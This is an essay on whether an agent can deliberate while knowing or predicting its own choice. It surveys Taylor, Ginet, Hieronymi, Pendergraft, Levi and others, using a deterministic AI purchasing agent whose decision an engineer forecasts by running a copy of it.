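# Deliberation, epistemic openness and self-prediction in deterministic AI agents

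## What deliberation, prediction and determinism mean here

Deliberation is working out what to do. Philosophers have long asked how it fits with knowledge of the future. A woman weighing two job offers seems not to know yet which one she will take, and if she did know, it is hard to say what would be left for her to weigh. The puzzle is harder when somebody else can compute the agent's choice in advance. This is possible in principle for humans, but it can be routine engineering for an AI agent, which is a program running from a stored state.

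Suppose a company uses an AI agent to do its purchasing. A supplier offers a two-year contract for packaging at a low price, with a heavy penalty for cancelling early, and the agent must accept or reject it by noon. At eleven an engineer saves the agent's complete state, starts a second run of the same program from that state on another machine, and gives it the same documents. Ten minutes later the second run ends with "accept". The original agent started late and is still comparing the price with the penalty. The engineer now knows what the original agent will decide, and she can tell it or not.

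The second run is a *copy*, meaning a run of the same program from the same internal state. The purchasing agent is a *deterministic agent*, meaning that the same program, internal state and input always produce the same output. If the engineer tells the agent what the copy did, she gives it an input that the copy never had, so the agent's verdict may differ from the copy's.

### Deciding and predicting

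The philosopher Derk Pereboom defines deliberation as "an active mental process whose aim is to figure out what to do" from among mutually incompatible alternatives. Caruso (2020) adopts this definition in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*. The process may include weighing reasons but need not. Caruso cites Richard Taylor's remark that the goal of deliberation is a decision to act, and contrasts this with merely forming a belief about which action one will perform. He also cites Yishai Cohen, who adds that a deliberator intends the process to help explain what she ends up doing. The engineer's reasoning about the agent explains her belief but does not affect the contract.

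*Rational* deliberation also requires that the agent's relevant beliefs be consistent. In Caruso's example, a person cannot rationally deliberate about whether to walk home or fly there by her own powers if she believes that she is human and that humans cannot fly. Much of the debate over determinism is about whether someone who deliberates while believing in it has beliefs that are inconsistent in this way.

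Pereboom's definition refers to a mental process, and one may doubt that a program has any. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) proposes that a system counts as an agent that chooses if we have good explanatory reasons to view it as one. The purchasing agent would pass this test if explanations such as "it rejected the offer because of the penalty" explain its behavior across many contracts better than a list of its low-level operations does. List concedes that a language model may give inconsistent answers to different prompts, which is a reason to doubt that it has stable beliefs and goals. The contract case assumes that the agent passes the test.

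Prediction differs from deliberation in the reasons that bear on it. In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) compares a player who expects to lose a match because her opponent is better with one who decides to throw it. Both come to believe that they will lose. The first has used evidence to answer the question *whether she will* lose, which she could also ask about anyone else. The second has used what she takes to be reasons for losing to answer the question *whether to* lose, which she can ask only for herself.

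In the contract case, the copy's output and the agent's past record bear on whether the agent will accept, while the price and the penalty bear on whether to accept. The low price is both a reason to accept and, to somebody who knows how the agent treats prices, a sign that it will. Hieronymi notes that another person's say-so can also bear on the predictive question, though "evidence" may be a poor word for it, so an announcement by the engineer counts as a basis for prediction. The agent's certainty that it will accept is not a decision to accept. Some philosophers infer that a deliberator must put such certainty aside while she decides. Hieronymi rejects this inference, citing cases in which people are already certain what they will decide.

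A *self-prediction* is a belief or probability about its own future choice that an agent forms from evidence rather than by choosing. Decision theorists call a degree of belief expressed as a probability a *credence*. An *act credence* is an agent's credence about which of its present options it will choose. If the purchasing agent finds in its record that it accepted nine of the last ten offers of this kind, and gives a probability of 0.9 to accepting this one, that probability is an act credence.

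Philosophers say that both deciding and predicting "settle" a question. Alonso (2017), in *Intending, Settling, and Relying*, traces the idea through the work of Gilbert Harman, Michael Bratman and David Velleman. On their accounts, an intention settles a matter in the world because it tends to cause the action, and in the mind because the agent treats the action as fixed in further planning. Once the purchasing agent intends to accept, it can drop the rival supplier's offer, stop comparing and book warehouse space. *Practical settling* means closing the question of what to do by forming an intention, and *epistemic settling* means closing the question of what one will do by forming a belief. The second use fits the proposal of Weatherson (2024), in *Belief*, that to believe something is to take it to be settled. Epistemic settling doesn't require certainty. Pereboom counts a proposition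 as settled for an agent who believes it and disregards any remaining doubt, for instance for the purpose of deliberating.

Philosophers disagree about how far practical and epistemic settling can be separated. Harman and Velleman hold that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it, so on their view practical settling involves epistemic settling. Bratman denies this. On his account, the agent could firmly intend to accept while doubting that the supplier's website will be working before noon. Velleman connects the two most closely, treating an intention as a self-fulfilling belief that the agent adopts because it wants the belief to come true. A belief that the purchasing agent merely took over from the engineer would not count as an intention.

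### Determinism and openness

*Determinism* is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including every choice. "Fix" here means "logically entail". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, a world is deterministic if its complete state at one time and its laws together entail its state at all later times.

The entry distinguishes this thesis from fatalism, the view that some or all events will happen no matter what anyone does. If the packaging contract were fated, the company would end up bound by it even if the agent concluded that the penalty was ruinous. Determinism does not imply this. The agent's comparison of price and penalty helps produce the outcome, and the same program might have rejected the offer if the penalty had been twice as large.

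Determinism is also distinct from predictability, although a famous passage by Pierre-Simon Laplace conflates them. Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and every position at one instant and could calculate the whole future from them. According to the encyclopedia, no being inside a world like ours could do that, and chaos may prevent even a short-term forecast of a small part of it. Conversely, some parts of a world could be highly predictable even if the world as a whole were not deterministic. The purchasing agent is deterministic as long as its program, state and input together fix its output, even if chance governs which e-mails reach it.

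Determinism seems to threaten deliberation because a deliberator ordinarily takes several options to be open. *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives* calls it seemingly undeniable that deliberators presume themselves free to take any one of a range of alternatives. But "open" can mean two things. An option is *metaphysically open* when the past and the laws of nature leave it possible. It is *epistemically open* to someone when nothing they know or treat as settled rules it in or out. If determinism is true and the agent will accept, rejecting was never metaphysically open. Epistemic openness depends on the knower, so at ten past eleven rejecting is epistemically closed to the engineer but still open to the agent.

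Peter van Inwagen holds that anyone who deliberates between two actions shows by her behaviour that she believes each is possible for her. Philosophers disagree about which sense of "possible" this requires. Caruso follows Pereboom in thinking that epistemic openness is enough, provided the deliberator also believes in her own *deliberative efficacy*, meaning that in normal conditions she would take whichever option she judged best because of that judgment.

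List defends a further sense of possibility, which depends on the level at which we describe a system. A micro-level description of the purchasing agent covers every binary operation in its hardware, while a macro-level description mentions only such things as goals and beliefs. Many different micro-states fit the same macro-level description. Suppose that two micro-states both amount to "wants low costs, worries about the penalty", but one leads to acceptance and the other to rejection. The exact micro-state allows only one outcome, but the macro-state alone allows either, and List argues that the macro-level alternatives are the ones that matter for choosing. He does not conclude that a choosing agent must be hard to predict. An exact copy of the agent reproduces its micro-state, so the engineer could make her forecast whether or not List is right.

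### Running a language model deterministically

The purchasing agent is a language model connected to the company's files and e-mail. Such a model writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a single step with made-up numbers. From its context (the instructions, the documents and the text so far) the model computes a score z for every token it could write next, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

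p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

For four candidates with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, the probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Fixed weights (the numbers learned in training) and a fixed context give the same probabilities each time, if the arithmetic runs in the same way. A procedure called the decoder then picks a token and adds it to the context, and the cycle starts again. A greedy decoder, which engineers call temperature zero, always takes the most probable token. A sampling decoder draws a number between 0 and 1 and takes the first candidate if the number is below 0.637, the second if it is between 0.637 and 0.839, and so on. The draws come from a pseudo-random generator, which is a deterministic algorithm, so the same seed (starting value) gives the same draws.

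A copy will therefore match its original token for token. Equal contexts give equal probabilities, equal draws then pick the same token, and adding that token keeps the contexts equal for the next step. Any reasoning the model writes before its verdict also consists of tokens, so the engineer's copy reproduces the whole comparison of price and penalty, not just the last line. She must also replay saved files and messages, because fixing the seed doesn't stop a live database from changing. Deployed systems still often vary between runs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that running one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero gave 80 different answers, because servers process requests in batches and the batch size changes the rounding in the arithmetic. When the company substituted routines that give the same result at any batch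 size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 on a separate test job.

### Three questions

*Does knowing what one will choose rule out deliberating about it?* Suppose the purchasing agent learns, and fully believes, that it will accept. It has then settled the epistemic question of what it will do. Whether it can still settle the practical question of what to do depends on how settling one question affects the other.

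*Can a deliberator have that knowledge at all?* The engineer clearly can, but she is not the one deliberating. The agent would have to work out its choice before making it or hear it from her, and hearing it may change the choice. A *self-consistent forecast* is one that stays true after the agent it concerns has been told it. If c(f) is what the agent does when told forecast f, the forecast is self-consistent when c(f) = f. A *counterpredictor* is an agent or device that learns a forecast of its action and does something else. The purchasing agent would be one if it were instructed to do the opposite of whatever anybody predicted. Whether a deliberator can know its choice in advance is independent of whether such knowledge rules out deliberation. The knowledge might rule out deliberation but be impossible to get, in which case the conflict would never arise, or it might be easy to get and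 compatible with deliberation.

The openness that a deliberator faces may be only a lack of knowledge, in which case it should disappear for the purchasing agent, as it did for the engineer, once the agent knows the outcome. Hieronymi instead ties openness to the requirement that a deliberator regard the future as depending in part on her decision. A choice could depend on her decision even if she already knew what she would decide. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* (2016) examines three accounts that appeal to the idea that the evidence a deliberator has while deliberating does not determine what she decides. Two of them identify decisions with beliefs and hold that the agent can justifiably form those beliefs without constraint from the evidence. On such a view, the purchasing agent's freedom would lie in what it may believe about its own choice, and not only in a lack of information.

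## Can you deliberate when you already know what you will decide?

Suppose a governor who has yet to consider a prisoner's case tells reporters, "I am, as a result of my forthcoming deliberations, going to reprieve Smith." Pendergraft's *Against deliberation restrictions* discusses this line, from Richard Taylor's 1964 paper *Deliberation and Foreknowledge*, as support for the thesis that people who deliberate cannot already know what they will decide. The remark sounds wrong because "going to reprieve Smith" sounds as if the governor is reporting a decision, while "forthcoming deliberations" implies that he has not made one. If he has decided, the deliberations will be a sham, and if he has not, it is hard to see how he could know the outcome, since people usually learn what they are going to do by deciding it.

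Taylor's other example is a bridegroom who sees the preparations for his own wedding. Taylor holds that if the bridegroom takes them as reliable signs that he is about to marry, he cannot deliberate about whether to marry.

Taylor concluded from this that determinism is false. Lee (2004), in *Taylor's Deliberation Argument*, sets out the argument in three premises: we can deliberate about whether we will do something; if it is possible to know beforehand what we will do, we cannot deliberate about whether we will do it; and if determinism is true, it is possible to know beforehand what we will do. But the second premise goes well beyond the two examples. The governor and the bridegroom have the knowledge themselves, or think they do, whereas the premise implies that they could not deliberate even if only someone else had it. In the packaging case, the engineer's knowledge does not stop the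 purchasing agent from comparing the price with the penalty. Taylor's examples apply to the agent only once the engineer tells it what she knows.

### Ginet's argument that decisions have no causes

Carl Ginet had argued in a similar way about deciding in *Can the Will Be Caused?* (1962). Oldenquist (1967), in *Self-Prediction*, sets the argument out in roughly these steps, where "possible" means logically possible:

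1. If it is possible for a decision to have causes, it is possible for a person to know what her own decision will be before she makes it.
2. It is not possible for a person to know what her own decision will be before she makes it.
3. Therefore it is not possible for a decision to have causes.

The first premise rests on the common view that if earlier conditions are enough to cause an event, someone who knew those conditions and the relevant laws could predict it. Ginet applies this to the person who will make the decision as well as to onlookers.

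The second premise rests on a dilemma. Suppose a woman says today that she knows which job she will try to get tomorrow. Either she has already made up her mind, or she thinks that what she tries to do is not up to her. She has nothing left to decide tomorrow in either case. Kapitan (1984), in *Can God Make up His Mind?*, adds that for Ginet deciding takes a person from uncertainty to a kind of knowledge, which is impossible for someone who already has that knowledge. Oldenquist doubts that decisions supply such knowledge. The woman may lose her nerve, change her mind or die before morning, so by deciding she learns only what she has decided, not what she will do.

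Stuart Hampshire and H. L. A. Hart described the relevant kind of knowledge in *Decision, Intention and Certainty* (1958). According to the summary in Ogleznev's *Intentionality in Herbert Hart's legal philosophy* (2011), they held that a person's certainty about her own voluntary actions does not rest on evidence and is necessarily connected with deciding and intending. When somebody who has been wavering says "I know now what I will do", she is expressing a decision rather than reporting a discovery about herself. Soteriou's *Determining the Future* distinguishes this kind of view from one based on evidence by asking what it would take to give each up. A woman who has decided to go out tomorrow can stop assuming that she will go simply by changing her plans, but she cannot stop believing that the tide will come in at six unless her evidence changes.

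This makes Ginet's second premise ambiguous. If "know" means the certainty that comes from deciding, the premise is true but nearly trivial, because nobody can have the result of a decision before making it. If "know" also covers knowledge from evidence, such as a friend's prediction or a copy's output, Hampshire and Hart's observation does not support the premise. The argument depends on this second meaning, because a person who worked out her decision from its causes would know it from evidence. The dilemma about the two jobs is meant to provide the missing support, but it does so only if nobody can predict her own choice from evidence while still thinking the choice is up to her.

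### From ignorance to the absence of causes

Even if Ginet is right that nobody can know her own decision in advance, his conclusion about causes depends on the first premise, which there are good reasons to reject. A woman cannot know beforehand that her friends will surprise her with a party on Friday, because then it would not be a surprise. The surprise still has ordinary causes, and her friends know them. A person may be unable to know about an event in advance because of her own part in it, even if nothing is missing from its causes. Oldenquist reports a similar objection from A. J. Stenner, who held that an event can be predictable in principle without being predictable in all possible circumstances.

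A separate argument about prediction also counts against the first premise. Suppose that certain circumstances are enough to make Ann decide to sell her house, and that she knows all about the past and the laws of nature. To be sure that those circumstances are sufficient, she must first rule out that her own prediction, added to them, would make her decide to keep the house. If she does, her knowledge that the prediction is harmless might also affect her decision, so she has to rule that out too, and so on endlessly. If this regress is sound, Ann's decision can have a complete set of causes even though she can never establish beforehand that the set is complete. Oldenquist points out that a simple machine that reads predictions from punched cards and does the opposite would raise the same difficulty, yet no one would conclude that its movements lacked causes.

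However, the regress gives little support to Ginet's second premise, because it concerns only predictions that take account of every relevant cause. Most knowledge of what people will do does not rest on such predictions. Ann's sister may know that Ann will sell because Ann has talked about little else for a year, and Ann may learn from her sister that she will sell.

For the purchasing agent, Ginet's conclusion about causes is less interesting than his claim that an agent cannot know its choice and still go on to make it. The agent is deterministic, so if the conclusion were right, it could never decide anything, whether or not anyone told it the outcome. The claim about knowledge remains even if we set that conclusion aside.

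### Deliberating, deciding and acting on purpose

That claim comes in several strengths. Hunt (1992), in *Omniprescient Agency*, distinguishes three principles:

- One cannot *deliberate* over what one already knows is going to happen.
- One cannot *make a decision* about what one already knows is going to happen.
- One cannot *intentionally do or refrain from doing* what one already knows is going to happen.

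In each case the person must have the knowledge before deliberating, deciding or intending. Hunt notes that defenders may also require the person to remain fully conscious of it while deliberating. Without that requirement the principle would be too easy to refute, since, as Kapitan remarks, a man trying to decide whether to go to a concert might have a justified belief that he will go without being fully conscious of it.

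Taylor's governor illustrates the principle about deliberating, and Ginet's argument uses the one about deciding. These two principles differ because people make many decisions without deliberating. The principle about intentional action is the most sweeping, since it implies that someone with complete foreknowledge could not do anything on purpose. Hunt challenges it with a story by Alvin Goldman, who imagines finding a book of predictions that always come true. The last entry says that he will take his own life in five years. He believes it, but his life is going well and he does not intend to do it. He would form that intention only if his circumstances became much worse. Someone can therefore believe that they will form an intention without yet having it, and the belief does not prevent them from forming it later.

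### The last plaintiff and the friend on the telephone

Pendergraft argues against the principle about deliberating with a case he credits to Hunt. Gavin is one of many plaintiffs in a class-action lawsuit. The defendants call the plaintiffs in one at a time and make each a now-or-never offer. Gavin is last. Everyone before him has accepted, though all are under oath not to reveal the terms. Gavin has no great interest in the details or the money, and no reason to think he will differ from the rest, so he comes to know that he will accept. Then he enters the room and hears the offer. Pendergraft sees nothing to prevent Gavin from weighing acceptance against rejection while still knowing that he will accept, since he has yet to settle the practical question of what to do.

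On this account, the governor's remark sounds odd because epistemic settling usually follows practical settling, so we assume that a man who knows what he will do has already decided to do it. The remark would sound less odd if his knowledge came from another source. He might say, for example, that his secretary had watched him decide forty such cases, had never guessed wrong and expected a reprieve in this one. He could then sensibly add that he would start on the file tonight.

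However, Gavin's indifference weakens the case. It helps explain how he can know what he will do before he hears the terms, but it also suggests that he has already decided to go along with the others. Pendergraft's variation avoids this problem. In it, Gavin knows nothing about the other plaintiffs, and he has seen the terms and has a day to think about them. He shows them to his wife, who in some ways knows him better than he knows himself, and she tells him he will accept. He believes her, but Pendergraft holds that he can still spend the day working out whether he should accept.

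Pendergraft also quotes a case from Nelkin's *Making Sense of Freedom and Responsibility* (2011). You are watching overtime in a championship basketball game when a friend calls, desperate to talk about a sudden death in the family. In the past you have always deliberated in such situations and decided to talk, and you know that you will decide the same way today. Nelkin says that you have not yet deliberated, but that you can and do. This case is more familiar than the lawsuit with secret terms, and for that reason less decisive. Someone who always puts a grieving friend before a game may have a standing policy of doing so, in which case, when she reflects, she is only applying a decision she made long ago.

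### Certain but not impervious

Hieronymi's cases go further, because the people in them are certain what they will do. In what she calls happy cases, someone is certain that she will take the job or marry her partner, and would also have herself do so. Hieronymi thinks it would be unreasonable for such a person *not* to make the decision. To explain why, she distinguishes an outcome that is certain from one that is impervious to a person's efforts, meaning that it does not depend on what she decides.

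Certainty and imperviousness can each occur without the other. Our eventual death is both certain and impervious to our decisions, so it makes no sense to decide whether to die someday, and we should plan around the fact. But suppose a woman has a genetic condition with a 30 percent chance of becoming a terminal illness, and none of her decisions will change that chance. Deciding whether to prevent the illness is just as unreasonable even though the outcome is uncertain, because here imperviousness alone makes the decision pointless. By contrast, when someone is certain she will take a job, the outcome still depends on her decision, and she is certain of it partly because she is certain how she will decide. It would be a mistake for her to treat it like her death and merely wait for it to happen.

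Hieronymi grants that deciding involves alternatives, since "whether to take the job" is a yes-or-no question, but she denies that a person must see both futures as real possibilities. A person can settle whether two times two is four without seriously considering that it is not. Hieronymi requires only that the person regard the future as depending in part on their decision.

Pendergraft reaches a similar conclusion by listing things that do block deliberation in a rational agent. A man cannot deliberate about taking an elevator he doesn't know exists, or about making something travel faster than light if he knows this is impossible. He also cannot deliberate about his vote if he knows a neuroscientist will force him to choose a particular candidate whatever he thinks. A person can know how he will decide without facing any of these obstacles.

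### Has the agent already decided?

Defenders of Taylor and Ginet most often reply that a person who knows what she will decide has already decided. Philip Quinn proposed the example of Smith, who knows that if White invites him to a concert tomorrow, he will decide to go. Smith learns that White will invite him, and infers that he will decide to go. Kapitan answers by distinguishing *forming* a decision from *rehearsing* it. Kapitan once decided in the evening to swim at nine the next morning, and when he woke he thought of the swim again as something he was going to do, without making up his mind a second time. In the same way, Smith knows what he will do because he already intends to go if White asks him. When he learns that White will ask, he forms the intention to go, and tomorrow he will only rehearse it.

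This is a good answer to Quinn, because Smith's knowledge plausibly comes from his own conditional intention. It is less convincing for Michael Stocker's example of an engaged man who hates winter sports. His fiancée loves skiing, and he knows that his tastes will come to match hers, so he knows that next winter he will decide to ski. Kapitan suggests that the man, eager to please her, may already intend to ski. Perhaps he does, but his foreknowledge alone is not evidence of that. If knowing what one will decide always counts as having decided, Ginet's thesis is true by definition and we learn nothing from it about deliberation. The better test is whether the man behaves as if he has settled the practical question, for example by no longer weighing whether to ski and starting to look at skis. Kapitan is unsure that the thesis is a law of decision-making, and calls for deeper psychological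 investigation.

Hieronymi grants that the reply is tempting when a woman predicts her choice by thinking about what matters to her, because she is then reviewing the reasons that would lead her to decide, and may end up deciding. Hieronymi therefore considers a prediction based on testimony. A close friend or therapist is confident that a woman will adopt a child, and the woman trusts the prediction, saying "Yes, I know I will." But the decision is momentous, and she does not yet see the reasons in the way her friend expects her to. As she slowly comes to see them that way, she grows more confident in the prediction, because her friend really does know her well. Kapitan could insist that she had decided at the start only by saying that she decided before the reasons had persuaded her.

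In Hieronymi's other, more fanciful example, a woman who has trouble keeping up her morning walks pays neuroscientists to ensure that every day at 7:30 she will decide to go. One cold morning she loses her resolve and decides to stay on the couch. She is still confident that the scientists will change her mind, and at 7:30 she thinks, "eh, fine, I'll go for a walk." Her most recent decision was to stay at home, so she had not already decided to walk. This is a strong case against the principle about deciding but a much weaker one against the principle about deliberating, because nothing she thinks about beforehand affects what she decides at 7:30. The scientists are similar to the one who fixes the vote in Pendergraft's list. The adoption case does not have this weakness, since there the woman's own thinking leads her to the choice.

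### Only explaining, or not quite certain

A defender may instead say that Gavin is not deliberating in the negotiating room, but already knows that he will accept and is looking at the terms to find out why. Pendergraft objects that Gavin must then have chosen before he knew what the offer was, which would be odd to say about every such case. Suppose also that Gavin came across a clause obliging him to pay the defendants' costs. If he were only trying to explain his acceptance, he would find the clause puzzling. But if he is ready to count it against the offer, and perhaps reject the offer because of it, he is deliberating.

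But that readiness also suggests that he is not certain. The defender can therefore concede that Gavin *knows* he will accept, in the everyday sense in which people know things that could turn out otherwise, and claim that certainty would have stopped him from deliberating. This seems to be the best of the three replies, at least against the plaintiff, because Gavin's evidence consists of what other people did, and a ruinous clause would be a reason to doubt that he will do the same. But it makes the thesis much weaker. Taylor said that deliberators are ignorant of the outcome, whereas this reply allows them to know it if they leave room for doubt. Rabinowicz reports in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* that Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn defend a stronger thesis, on which a deliberator does not even have a probability for her own choice.

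Pendergraft thinks the retreat to certainty fails too. If a person can still deliberate when their knowledge comes from testimony or past experience, he does not see why stronger justification for the same belief should take that ability away. We cannot deliberate about some things we are certain of, but he thinks this is because we have no control over them. This agrees with Hieronymi's point about imperviousness. A defender of the retreat therefore has to find an outcome that is certain and depends on the agent's decision, but that the agent still cannot deliberate about.

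### A deliberator who knows everything

An all-knowing God would have no doubts. Pendergraft reconstructs an argument by Peterson and colleagues that if God makes decisions, he deliberates at some time. They argue that nobody can deliberate while knowing the result, so at that time there is something God does not know. Peterson and colleagues conclude that omniscience must exclude the results of God's own deliberations.

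Kapitan concludes instead that an omniscient God cannot make decisions. He argues that anyone who decides takes her options to be open, and that an open option must be contingent relative to some set of propositions, meaning that neither the option nor its opposite follows from the set. Kapitan suggests that this set can be everything the agent believes at the time. This works well for people, including determinists, since a person can believe that causes fix her choice without knowing what those causes are. But an omniscient being believes every truth, including truths about what he will decide. Nothing is contingent relative to those beliefs, so no option is open to him. Quinn had suggested that God might have made all his decisions at the first moment of time, so that he never knew them beforehand. Kapitan replies that the options would still have to seem open to God at that moment, and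 that they would not.

Hunt accepts that a decider must take her options to be open, but rejects Kapitan's choice of S. He would include only the agent's beliefs about earlier times, because future events are not part of the circumstances in which she acts. Counting them repeats the mistake in an argument reportedly made during the bombing of London in 1940, that precautions are useless if a bomb will kill you and unnecessary if it will not. The fact that you *will* survive does not mean that you would have survived without taking shelter. In *Prescience and Providence*, Hunt (1993) makes the same point about Sally, whose belief that she will marry Chester gives her no grounds for thinking that she *must* marry him or that she cannot do anything else.

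Hunt's proposal protects deliberation by a God who simply sees the future, but it offers less protection to an agent that could deduce its choice from the past. Hunt accepts that if a deliberator had beliefs about the past from which he could deduce his decision, they would give him a reason to doubt that it was up to him. If the purchasing agent knew its own program, state and input in full, and could work out the result, it could deduce its verdict from beliefs about how things already stood. Rejecting the contract would then be closed to it on Hunt's test, but still open on Hieronymi's, because the deduction would include the agent's own comparison of the price and the penalty, and the outcome would depend on that comparison.

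Pendergraft thinks that God has no need to deliberate, because the only reason to weigh options is to find out which would best serve one's goals, and God already knows. Pendergraft thinks God responds to prayer without weighing anything, just as a father fetches a glass of water when his son asks for one. Gavin and the woman considering adoption differ from God because, although they know what they will do, Gavin has not yet judged the terms, and she has not yet come to see her reasons as sufficient.

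The purchasing agent is in that position too when the engineer tells it that the copy accepted. It knows the decision but not how the price compares with the penalty, so it still has something to work out. If it trusts the copy's reasoning, the message is also evidence that accepting is the better choice, and the agent might reasonably stop deliberating and accept. It would stop because it had an answer about what to do, and it could have taken the same advice from a competent colleague whose opinion didn't predict its choice.

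## Levi's claim that deliberation crowds out prediction

Levi and Spohn hold that an agent should have no act credences at all while it is deciding. Levi's slogan for this is that deliberation crowds out prediction. They would object even if the purchasing agent's record gave it an act credence of only 0.9 in accepting the packaging contract. Someone who thinks that only certainty stops deliberation would not object, because 0.9 leaves room for doubt. Levi and Spohn's claim goes well beyond Ginet's thesis about knowledge, and the main arguments for it concern what a deliberator would do if offered a bet on her own choice.

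### Credences as betting rates

Many decision theorists define credence in terms of bets. The approach goes back to Frank Ramsey, who proposed in 1926 to measure a degree of belief by how far a person is prepared to act on it. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, quote his remark that whenever we go to the station we are betting that a train will run.

Rabinowicz describes how bets can be used to measure credence. A bet on a proposition has a price C, which the bettor pays win or lose, and a stake S, which she receives if the proposition is true. The bet is fair for her if she is equally willing to buy or sell it, and her *betting rate* is then C/S. This method takes her betting rate to be her credence, so if 90 is her fair price for a bet that pays 200 if it rains, her credence in rain is 90/200 = 0.45. The method requires the ratio to stay the same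 when the stake changes, at least for modest sums.

Rabinowicz distinguishes two versions of Levi's claim:

- *Weak thesis:* someone who is choosing does not give a probability of one or zero to any of her options.
- *Strong thesis:* someone who is choosing does not give her options any probabilities.

Both theses concern only the agent's current choice. Levi allows the agent to have a credence about what it will choose next month, just as it can about what a rival company will choose. The strong thesis also permits conditional probabilities, such as the probability that the agent will accept if the supplier cuts the price.

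In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) objects to the wording of the weak thesis. A deliberator can be certain that she will take exactly one of her options, which is already a trivial prediction about her choice. More importantly, something can have probability zero and still be possible. If a fair coin were tossed forever, it is logically possible that the proportion of heads would not settle at one half, although the probability of this is zero. Levi therefore states the weak thesis in terms of *serious possibility*, meaning consistency with everything the agent fully believes. A deliberator must regard each of her options as a serious possibility, whatever its probability, which is close to saying that her options must be epistemically open.

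### Spohn's bets on the worse option

Suppose the purchasing agent is choosing between contract A, which is worth 6 to it, and contract B, which is worth 10, in the same units as the bets. Without a bet, it chooses B. Now suppose it is offered a bet that costs 5 and pays 10 if it chooses A. Buying the bet and choosing A would give it 6 + 10 − 5 = 11, which is more than the 10 it would get from B, so it buys the bet and chooses A. If the bet instead cost 1 and paid 4, buying it and choosing A would give only 6 + 4 − 1 = 9, so the agent would refuse the bet and choose B.

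No credence in A fits this behavior. The purchasing agent buys a bet priced at 0.5 of the stake but refuses one priced at 0.25, which has better odds. An agent that bet according to its credence would buy both if its credence was above 0.5, only the one with better odds if it was between 0.25 and 0.5, and neither if it was below 0.25. The purchasing agent instead buys a bet when the prize minus the price exceeds 4, the gap between the contracts, so it would pay almost 6 for a prize of 10 and almost 96 for a prize of 100. Spohn concluded in 1977 that neither betting rates nor credences make sense for one's own acts.

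Rabinowicz replies to Spohn that the agent may refuse the more expensive bet, even though winning it would be worthwhile. After buying the bet, the agent wins only if it goes on to choose A, and it may doubt that it will. It would have no doubt if it were certain that it would choose rationally. But an agent that is certain of this, and can work out which option is best, is certain what it will choose, which the weak thesis rules out. Spohn would then be defending the strong thesis by denying the weak one.

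The argument survives in a modified form. Suppose the agent thinks it likely, but not certain, that it would make the matching choice after buying a bet. Offering a bet on A then makes A more probable, because the agent expects to buy the bet and then choose A. A betting rate is supposed to measure a credence the agent already has, but here the offer changes that credence. Rabinowicz accepts that present options therefore have no betting rates, but he concludes that betting rates cannot measure some credences, not that those credences don't exist.

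In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) also thinks that a rational deliberator can have credences for her options, and he gives an example that strongly supports Rabinowicz's inference. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he had a bet that paid a million dollars for falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying, and his confidence would drop sharply. But it would be absurd to conclude from this that he has no credence about falling asleep on an ordinary night.

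Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that would not interfere with the choice. The agent agrees to a price for a bet on A, and the other party decides later whether the agent will buy or sell it. If the agent has no idea which it will be, the agreement gives it no extra reason to choose or avoid A. Suppose its credence in A is 0.3 and the stake is 10. At a price of 4 it would expect to lose 1 if it had to buy, and at a price of 2 it would expect to lose 1 if it had to sell. If it judges each agreement by the worse of the two expectations, it will accept only a price of 3, which reveals its credence. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely completely uncertain about what the other party will do, so this shows only that act credences could have some connection to betting.

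### Levi's bet on the better option

Levi starts with a bet on the option that the agent prefers. Keep the same two contracts, and suppose that somebody offers the agent a bet on B that pays 10 and costs P. The agent now has four options, with these values:

| | Buy the bet on B | Refuse the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Choose B | 20 − P | 10 |
| Choose A | 6 − P | 6 |

If P is below 10, the best option is to buy the bet and choose B. If P is exactly 10, choosing B is equally good with or without the bet. The agent should therefore pay any price up to the full stake, which makes its betting rate for B equal to 1. If credences are betting rates, the agent is certain that it will choose B. Choosing A is then no longer a serious possibility, so by the weak thesis it is no longer an option.

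This reasoning applies whenever one option is better than another, which troubles Levi. Rules of rational choice, such as "choose the option with the highest expected value", should separate the options an agent may choose from those it may not. If having credences about its choice removes every inferior option, the rules have nothing to exclude. Levi doesn't call this a contradiction, since a person could accept that she never has more than one option, or at most several equally good ones. But he thinks accepting this would end any interesting theory of rational choice, so he denies that a deliberating agent has credences about its choice.

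Spohn's and Levi's arguments are more compatible than they first seem. If the stake is below 4, no bet can make A the better choice, so the agent will pay nothing for a bet on A and the full stake for a bet on B, which gives betting rates of 0 and 1, as Levi says. A larger stake can reverse the agent's preference, and then there is no single rate for A, as Spohn says.

Rabinowicz shows that Levi's reasoning leads to a contradiction when two options are equally good. Suppose A and B are both worth 10, and the agent may buy a bet on A or a bet on B, but not both. The agent could safely pay the full stake for either bet, since it could then make sure of winning. By Levi's reasoning, it would be certain that it will choose A and also certain that it will choose B. Levi replies that no rational agent would pay the full stake for both bets, and that only the bet on "A or B" has a rate of 1. But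 in Rabinowicz's example the agent can buy only one bet. The example suggests that the price an agent will pay for a bet on its own choice depends on what it can bring about rather than on what it expects to do.

### Can an agent consider the bet on its own?

Rabinowicz's main objection is that Levi has shown only that the agent would accept the combination of buying the bet and choosing B, not that it would buy the bet considered on its own. He compares the agent to a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle. She is willing to change lanes and accelerate, but if she doubts that she will change lanes, she had better not accelerate. Similarly, an agent that pays 10 for a bet that pays 10 gains nothing if it chooses B and loses 10 if it doesn't, so it should refuse the bet if it has the slightest doubt that it will choose B.

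Levi answers that his example rules out such a doubt. Buying the bet while choosing B is one of the agent's four options, and having an option means being certain that one will carry it out if one chooses it. The agent could consider the bet on its own only if it did not control the choice of contract. It could then have any credence that the evidence supported, but it would not be deliberating about the contract, so Levi's claim would not apply.

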